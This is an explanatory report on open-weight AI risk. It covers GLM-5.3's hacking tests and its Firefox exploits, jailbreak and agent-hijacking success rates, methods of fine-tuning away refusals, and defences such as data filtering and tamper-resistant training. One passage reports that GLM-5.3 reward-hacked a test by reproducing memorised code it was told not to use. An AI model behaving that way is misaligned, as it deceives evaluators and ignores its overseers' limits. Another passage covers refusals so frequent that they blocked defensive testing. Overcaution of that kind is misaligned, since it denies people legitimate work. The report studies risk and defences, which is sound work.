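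The safety non-profit SaferAI found an even larger difference, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. These refusals make Claude harder to misuse but also less useful for defence, as Hugging Face found when its own systems were broken into.

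In September, Anthropic reported simulated tests in which Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and knows its own defences in detail, so its comparison with Claude deserves some caution. However, other testers found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.3.

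One of those testers was the security company Irregular, which gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model never refused and completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

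Irregular also found that memorisation may inflate some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had memorised some of the original code, which helped it in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it might do worse on code it had never seen. Closed models also use memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's scores relative to theirs.

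日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits to be more than double its predecessor's. This was partly by design. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments.

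### Attacks on Firefox and Chrome

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an open model could attack software that millions of people use. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, often publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. During it, an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong, and attack people who don't have the update yet.

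In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per Firefox version and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks could have stolen a file from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page in the affected version, even if they didn't click on anything.

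Each successful attack cost about 1,000 dollars in computing, but Epoch spent more than 100,000 dollars on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to do some of that work, but could then reuse the setup whenever a new version came out.

GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Chrome, although Epoch spent around 100,000 dollars on that attempt too. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Hosting providers can monitor open models in principle, but no provider, including Z.ai, blocked or refused any of the work. Epoch was doing security research, but its activity was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

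Closed models can also turn software fixes into working exploits. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Anthropic's publicly available models could build some exploits too, but only with their safeguards switched off. Before models like these, attackers needed rare expertise and a lot of time to exploit the patch gap, the delay between a fix's release and its installation. GLM-5.3 made a similar ability available to people Anthropic would not have accepted as customers.

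This is the kind of evidence Kapoor and colleagues could not find in 2024, though it comes from an experiment rather than a crime. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, and suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to install.

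### How well can closed developers control misuse?

In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude in a cyber espionage campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the campaign as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic's safeguards had not prevented it, but the company detected it through monitoring and banned the accounts. If the spies had run an open model on their own servers, its developer could not have detected the campaign or cut off their access.

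The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on AI companies' own security analyses for its evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks. Companies can only report the misuse they detect, and developers of open models rarely have logs to search. Closed models therefore probably account for a larger share of recorded cases than of actual ones.

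Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that private use of open models is the greater danger. In his view, no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private agent that helps with many ordinary tasks could change it more than one that is very good at finding rare flaws. Anthropic's reports support part of this argument, since they describe people using Claude to run several stages of an attack. Saxe argues that someone with a private copy of an open model could do the same without anyone watching.

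People can get around bans by opening new accounts, as Anthropic found with distillers, or by buying access through unofficial resellers. If a hacker buys access from a reseller with a thousand other customers, the developer may see only the reseller's accounts and have trouble telling who sent what.

Developers of closed models can fix a known weakness more easily, as Anthropic did before it brought back Claude Fable 5. But some closed models are less well protected than others. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can patch their models, but until they do, an attacker may get as much help from those models as from an open one.

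Developers can also restrict who uses their most dangerous models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

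The value of the extra time depends on how defenders use it. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, so if the model is as close to Mythos Preview in ability as Anthropic suggests, Glasswing gave defenders a head start of less than five months. In that time, they had to fix the flaws they found and get users to install the updates.

A commentary in Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer, mainly by improving security in government and business. That world is some way off, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for an ordinary computer. Even if nobody can stop these abilities from spreading, delaying their spread by several months is worthwhile if defenders use the time well.

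### What has happened in practice?

In mid-September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were clearly using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. Sanabria saw no sign yet of a rise in attacks using zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, and attributes this to most criminals wanting easy money and years-old flaws still working well enough.

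Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further a few weeks later. More than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating an existing trend rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

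Many critical vulnerabilities were then disclosed, including some in GitLab, a widely used service for storing code, and people began calling the disclosures "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word, because changing how companies maintain software would be expensive and difficult. But he distinguished between extra work for technology companies and the failure of public infrastructure, which hadn't happened.

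Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Even with Epoch's Firefox exploit, a criminal would have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

The October surge doesn't settle the argument, because disclosures aren't attacks and would also rise if defenders were using AI to find and fix old flaws, which was Glasswing's purpose. Still, a surge of fixes can create new risks, because attackers can study each fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Organisations that are slow to update could therefore be worse off for a while, even if defenders found most of the flaws.

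According to Lambert, reports of actual hacks also increased, but the increase doesn't show which models the attackers used, or whether they used AI at all. Some attackers may have used cheap open models, and others may have bought access to closed ones from unofficial resellers.

Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. They can't have used public copies of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai hadn't released them yet, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were available.

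It is usually hard to tell which model an attacker used. Victims may recover the commands and malware but rarely the conversation that produced them. A closed developer can search its logs for matching requests, but the only record of a privately run model's use may be on the attacker's server. Any estimate of the share of attacks that involve open models would therefore be mostly guesswork.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, but that judgment no longer seems reliable for cyberattacks. In tests, open models can now do useful parts of an attacker's work cheaply, and they rarely refuse. Without them, though, some attackers would probably use closed models through resellers or false accounts, which would cost more and carry a higher risk of getting caught. Open weights have probably made misuse cheaper and harder to stop, but nobody knows how many additional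 attacks they have caused.

### Biological misuse

The evidence on hacking does little to show whether open models could help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI warns against extending its results to other fields. An agent can do much of the work of attacking a computer network, but making a pathogen also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model's advice may not be enough.

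Most public evidence on open models concerns which questions they will answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI keeps the questions private and did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. It reported that the model refused none of them and was only a few months behind leading closed models in ability. Neither result shows that a person could use the answers to do anything dangerous.

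Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. But those studies used much weaker models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

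Those companies had not confirmed a danger, only failed to rule one out. But if they were right to be cautious, an open model with similar knowledge is a greater concern, because users can remove its safeguards. A mistake could also be much harder to correct than one in software, where Mozilla could send out a fix within days.

To measure the marginal risk, researchers would have to compare novices who have an open model with novices who have only the internet, ideally on harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Some of the most informative results might be too dangerous to publish in full, so public evidence may stay limited even if governments and companies learn more.

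## Does outside scrutiny make open models safer?

Supporters of open weights respond to the evidence on misuse by arguing that anyone who can download a model can also test and repair it, so openness should make AI safer over time. The industry's main statement of this argument and a prominent reply to it both date from July 2026.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the Trump administration was considering action against open models after Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price. OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about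 AI development*, counts 235 signatories by early August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter. Both sides think open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. Neither wants a ban on open models, and both accept that a developer can't take back released weights. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

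The signatories write that openness may be one of the most important routes to safe AI, because many researchers can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also say open models strengthen defence against cyberattacks. Amodei doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

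The two sides also want different policies. The signatories would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Waiting for harm is riskier with an open model because it cannot be withdrawn after release.

### What each side stands to gain

In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) describes the financial interests behind the letter. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, and it plans to spend 26 billion dollars over five years on open-weight models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but its cloud business also earns money from open models. Venture capital firms invest in start-ups that can't afford to train large models themselves.

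Anthropic sells access to closed models. 吕 reports that it and OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public at valuations close to a trillion dollars, which cheap open models could threaten. According to The Next Web, the White House has also accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot executive credits the company's own design work. Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says that has never been his goal. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, directed the accusation of self-interest at Nvidia and Microsoft instead. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026) reports that he asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software for programming its chips, and what Microsoft's support for openness meant for Windows and Office.

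Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed, since OpenAI had much the same reasons as Anthropic to stay away. It is still a good reason to check the argument against evidence. For scrutiny to make open models safer on balance, five things have to be true:

1. More people can examine an open model than a closed one.
2. They find faults in it.
3. Someone fixes those faults.
4. The fixes reach the copies that people use.
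5. Defenders gain more from the open model than attackers do.

### How much research depends on open weights?

Some kinds of research are hardly possible without the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. It also found that researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and read the replies.

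*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at a leading machine learning conference, shows a similar split. Most of the findings rest on correlations, such as comparing a measurement across several models. When researchers went further, for example by changing something inside a model to see how its output changed, they mostly used open models. A language model compiled the catalogue and nobody checked whether the papers were right, so it is better evidence of how researchers study models than of whether their findings are true.

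*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that had used language models in research since 2023. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of papers that used several families of models included an open-weight one, as did 44.0% of papers that used only one family. These figures cover all research with language models, much of which has nothing to do with finding faults in them, such as a sociology study that uses an open model to sort interview transcripts.

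Researchers also study some open models much more than others. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in papers that used only one model family. The Kimi family appeared in 19 of those 16,125 papers, and in 4.8% of papers that used several families. Kimi's largest models are new and expensive to run, which probably explains much of this. But the pattern suggests that the most capable open models, which most need examining, may get less academic attention than small ones that fit on a university's existing computers.

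Outside research is more valuable if companies publish less of their own. Strauss, Moore and colleagues write in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that leading AI companies increasingly keep their research findings internal. Work on open models can also help closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, developers of closed models frequently adopt safety practices that others first developed on open models.

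### What have outsiders found?

Outsiders have found faults in open models, such as the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after politically sensitive prompts. In October 2026, Irregular found one in GLM-5.3. In one set of tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code it had memorised. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 still repeatedly output memorised code word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

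Irregular regards this as a form of reward hacking, here meaning that the model produces the expected answer by breaking a rule the test depends on. A tester who checked only the answers would have given the model full marks. Irregular therefore advises organisations to test how reliably such a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions.

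Irregular ran the officially released weights, so no hosting provider's filters or changes could have affected the results. But testers can also give a closed model instructions and see whether it obeys, and Irregular had already found closed models using memorised code. It is therefore hard to say how many of the known faults in open models a paying customer would have found without access to the weights.

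Developers' own evaluations leave much for outsiders to find. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models, then reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

Open models have not yet proved safer than closed ones in direct comparisons. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that attacks on AI agents running on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, succeeded 70.0% of the time when they came directly from the user and 32.8% of the time when they came through material the agent worked with. The closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did substantially better. But one fairly small model can't represent all open ones, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking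 better than other Chinese open-weight models. Such a comparison also can't show how much worse open models would be without outside scrutiny.

### How a fix spreads

The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which many people inspect and improve. But open-source projects, open-weight developers and closed services deliver fixes in different ways.

| | Open-source software | Open-weight model | Closed service |
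|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make a fix? | Anyone, but the project's maintainers decide whether to adopt it | Anyone can retrain a copy, but only the developer can update the official version | The provider |
| What changes? | Particular lines of code | The weights, or a filter around the model | The weights, filters or system prompt |
| How does it reach users? | Users install a new version, often automatically | Each operator has to switch to new files or add the filter | The provider changes its own servers |
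| What often goes wrong? | Incomplete fixes and late updates | Old and modified copies stay in use | Customers can't inspect or refuse the change |

Even in software, scrutiny works less well than the comparison suggests. *X.js* (2026) describes tests of known attacks on packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. In 94 cases, the attack still worked on the version that the official security notice listed as fixed. Some notices may have named the wrong version, but two packages were still vulnerable in their latest release. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000, and users who had updated them had good reason to think they were safe.

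An incomplete fix can also help attackers. In one case in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), the complete fix came 18 days late, while the first attempt was already public and could have given attackers a clue.

People can also find flaws much faster than they can deal with them. Z.ai keeps a public register of software flaws reported by several security teams. On 18 August, noze counted 2,436 entries, of which only 53 had full public details. Researchers normally withhold details until the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw.

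Fixing an open-weight model is harder because no particular line of code is wrong. If Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to obey the ban on memorised code, it would probably have to train the model further and publish new weights. A hosting provider could switch to them quickly, but a company that had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests on the new one, and might decide not to bother.

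*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that updates work only if downstream developers adopt them, which is not guaranteed. It adds that the benefits of outside scrutiny are "not automatic", because people also need the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

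Organisations may also reuse fine-tuned versions without repeating the original safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch for such models that requires no further training, so outsiders can sometimes supply a fix. But the study examined small models with one to two billion parameters, and each operator would still have to apply the patch.

Even tracing which models have inherited a flaw is hard. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 had served as the base for other public models, but those 136 had 419 descendants. The true number of descendants is probably higher, because Hugging Face has no record of copies that companies fine-tune privately.

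A closed provider has none of these difficulties. When Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5, every customer got it, including those who disliked the extra refusals. However, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research showing that providers' unannounced updates often make customers' existing prompts work less well. And if the provider ignores a fault, nobody else can fix the model.

The comparison with software is weakest for faults that help users do harm. A bank with a vulnerable web server wants the fix because the flaw puts the bank at risk, but a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 benefits from its weak refusals and has no reason to install a stricter version. New weights can protect willing users from insecure code or hijacked agents, but they can't take a compliant model away from someone who already has it.

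Developers therefore have to fix such faults before they release the weights. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners examined the model first. Outsiders could therefore look for faults without open weights, while a fix could still reach every copy. This evidently wasn't enough, since testers still easily got past the released model's safeguards.

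### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The signatories point out that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in supports their argument, since closed models refused much of the work and an open model did it. Even Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor and criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that its abilities can benefit defenders.

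Defenders don't always need open weights. Project Glasswing's partners found 10,000 vulnerabilities with a closed model under restricted access. Open weights matter more to defenders who would be denied access to a closed model or who can't send their data to another company.

Defenders also gain little from finding flaws that nobody has time to fix. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from more than 100 contributors, reports that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Maintainers' capacity to fix them has probably not grown as much.

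Amodei's main counterexample is biology, which the letter doesn't discuss. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even if it went well, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

Amodei presents this forecast as a worry that testing should settle. Some defences could also stop an attack before anyone needs a vaccine. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker from buying dangerous sequences. However, screening depends on suppliers everywhere taking part, and it would help less if attackers could manage with widely available materials.

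The signatories' claim is therefore plausible for software if fixes arrive quickly, but they give no reason to think it holds for biology. A model could help defenders in one field and attackers in the other, so evidence about cyber defence can't justify releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities.

### The argument from concentration

The signatories also argue that if most people rely on a few closed models, those models become single points of failure and a handful of companies gain power over everyone else. This argument doesn't depend on anyone finding or fixing faults.

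The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed how easily such a failure can happen. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness that other models shared. The Next Web compares this objection to the letter, since in both cases the complaint is that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. One difference, it adds, is that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, not to give the weights away.

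Open models can be points of failure too. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in a few popular base models can spread to many products and make them fail in similar ways. A hidden fault in Qwen could affect a great deal of research at once, although nobody could switch off every copy of the model overnight.

An open model only has to be good enough to keep essential work going to protect users against a shutdown. Many users could rely on one that lacks the most dangerous abilities, the kind Amodei calls a public good. This part of the argument supports having capable open models, but not necessarily releasing the weights of the most powerful ones.

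Reducing the power of the leading companies is harder. If the best model gives its owner a large advantage in research or business, an open model several months behind may not be enough to offset it. Someone who worries mainly about these companies' power therefore has a reason to want even the most capable models released.

A good reply starts with Tse and colleagues' point that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after that. Governments can regulate a powerful company, make it admit auditors or break it up. They could even require it to release its weights if they decided that its control had become too dangerous. They have no such options once a dangerous model is on thousands of private servers.

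This reply assumes that governments will be willing and able to control the companies, and will use that power well. The June order is not reassuring, since by Anthropic's account the government gave no specific details of its concern. But open weights offer only limited independence from powerful companies. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep it but still depends on Moonshot AI, or another company with enough money and chips, to train and release its successor.

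## Can open-weight models carry safeguards that last?

Developers can't patch the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Any safeguard against misuse therefore has to be in the weights at release and survive whatever people do to them later. A filter that runs alongside the model doesn't meet that standard, because anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

A model's refusals are in its weights, but developers usually train them in late, after the model has learned the material it should withhold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" and leaves the model's underlying abilities intact. More training can remove the wrapper. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's researchers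 did this to gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, it refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before.

Most people couldn't remove a model's safeguards themselves, but as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for everyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

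Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removal so laborious that few people manage it and, preferably, nobody publishes the result.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker can't uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to keep the models from learning biological knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need, such as certain laboratory techniques in virology.

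The filter first checks documents against a list of suspicious terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checks the remaining 8% and removes those it classifies as being about the unwanted topics. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list.

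O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering, as an attacker might, by training the filtered models on the missing material. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The same text did not give the filtered models any of the knowledge they lacked.

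The filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But O'Brien and colleagues claim this only for abilities unrelated to the filtered topics. They deliberately erred toward removing too much, so the filtering may also have removed biology that would be useful to a vaccine laboratory.

It is hard to say how much protection 10,000 steps gives. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and its 300 million tokens were only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training material, since the collection their attack text came from cost over 200,000 dollars to produce, and genuinely dangerous text should be harder to obtain. Casper and colleagues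 consider it unclear whether finding such material is much of an obstacle. O'Brien and Casper led both papers, so they are questioning their own earlier suggestion.

The experiment also used small models that had no training as chatbots and measured their knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses.

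### Where filtering has failed

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, perhaps because half of a dataset is still enough to learn from.

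In a 2026 review of the evidence, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but depends on methods that developers rarely describe in enough detail to compare. They find that filters that remove a whole field of science tend to leave a model with a lasting ignorance of it. Filters for narrower scientific topics or for general tendencies, such as toxic language, have done worse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts appear in a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive.

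Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a filter that removed it could ruin a coding model. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. It matters because the strongest public evidence that open models help attackers concerns hacking, while the best evidence for filtering comes from biology.

A filter also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested models on them with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they could still read and reason. An assistant with web search could find such material by itself.

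O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. But experts search better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues think models that know a subject may likewise search better than models that don't. If so, a filtered model would be less useful than an unfiltered one even to an attacker with a search engine, although Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

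Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using dangerous text in the prompt, which is a reason to combine the two methods. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put dangerous text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to mislead the model as well as keep it ignorant. This often raised its test scores, perhaps because the fake documents taught it enough vocabulary to guess well.

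### Training that resists tampering

Another approach takes a model that has already seen dangerous material and trains it so that later fine-tuning can't easily bring the knowledge back. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. Others, including circuit breaking, disrupt the model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up.

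Developers of these safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model "unlearn" knowledge. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a subject such as virology, so the model must still have had the knowledge.

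Casper and colleagues suggest starting this kind of training earlier, running it for longer, and preparing the model for a wider range of attacks. They also acknowledge that safeguards added after the main training may never completely remove some knowledge.

In July 2026, researchers from the technology company AE Studio and from Anthropic proposed a compromise called modular pretraining. It would separate selected abilities into modules during the model's initial training, so that the developer can leave a module out of the public release. If this works, a developer could train one model, publish it without the module for dangerous biology, and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through an API. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model to offer both versions.

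Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this method only at small scale. The method would also share some of the weaknesses of filtering. A model without the biology module could presumably still read a biology paper in its prompt, and separating hacking from programming would be no easier than it is with filtering. The method also depends on keeping the knowledge inside its module, because anything the rest of the model learned about the subject would be in the public files.

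### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers can also assess how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards and withhold the weights if it would be too dangerous. OpenAI made this assessment before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

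They wanted to compare the modified model with o3 and with other open models. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its "High" danger level, which for biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the modified model was weaker than o3, it was presumably below that level too. If other open models were already about as capable as the modified model, the release would add little risk.

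| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models of the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, but often by little |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking exercises | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated networks | Both failed every one without hints | Not tested |

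Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. Extra training on hacking made almost no difference. The model already answered every request in the hacking tests, and most of its failures had more general causes, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio, a non-profit, helped to run some of the tests. OpenAI also didn't give the other open models in the comparison the same malicious training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated those models, which would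 make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller than it looked.

### Does a worst-case test stay valid?

The weights of a published model don't change, but people get better at using them. Wallace and colleagues list several things they didn't try, such as larger training sets, specialised hacking software, and restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Their result is therefore an estimate of what a skilled team could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, rather than a permanent upper limit.

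GLM-5.3 shows how far off such an estimate could be. According to Z.ai's model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from further training. These include a leap in hacking ability that came faster than Z.ai expected, even though Z.ai knew GLM-5.2 better than any outsider could. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2's weights by then. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 that tried only a little extra training, as OpenAI's did for hacking, might have missed most of this potential. Few attackers could match Z.ai's resources, but a rival company or a government might.

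Much stronger open models have come out since gpt-oss, so an attacker now has little reason to spend millions improving it. An old test's comparison with other models can therefore overstate how much a model's release still matters, even though the test may also understate what the model could do.

But a developer that looks only at the risk each release adds can miss how that risk accumulates. If each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, every release passes because something nearly as good is already available. After ten releases, the best open model may be far more dangerous than anyone would have approved in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the total risk as well.

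### How Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai then gave a wider group API access and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, noze reports.

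News reports disagree about the licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it as MIT, but describes a model the size of GLM-5.3-Flash. The full model's Hugging Face page lists the custom licence, which includes a security review for the largest hosting businesses. That review doesn't keep the model from attackers, since anyone can download the files without applying for access.

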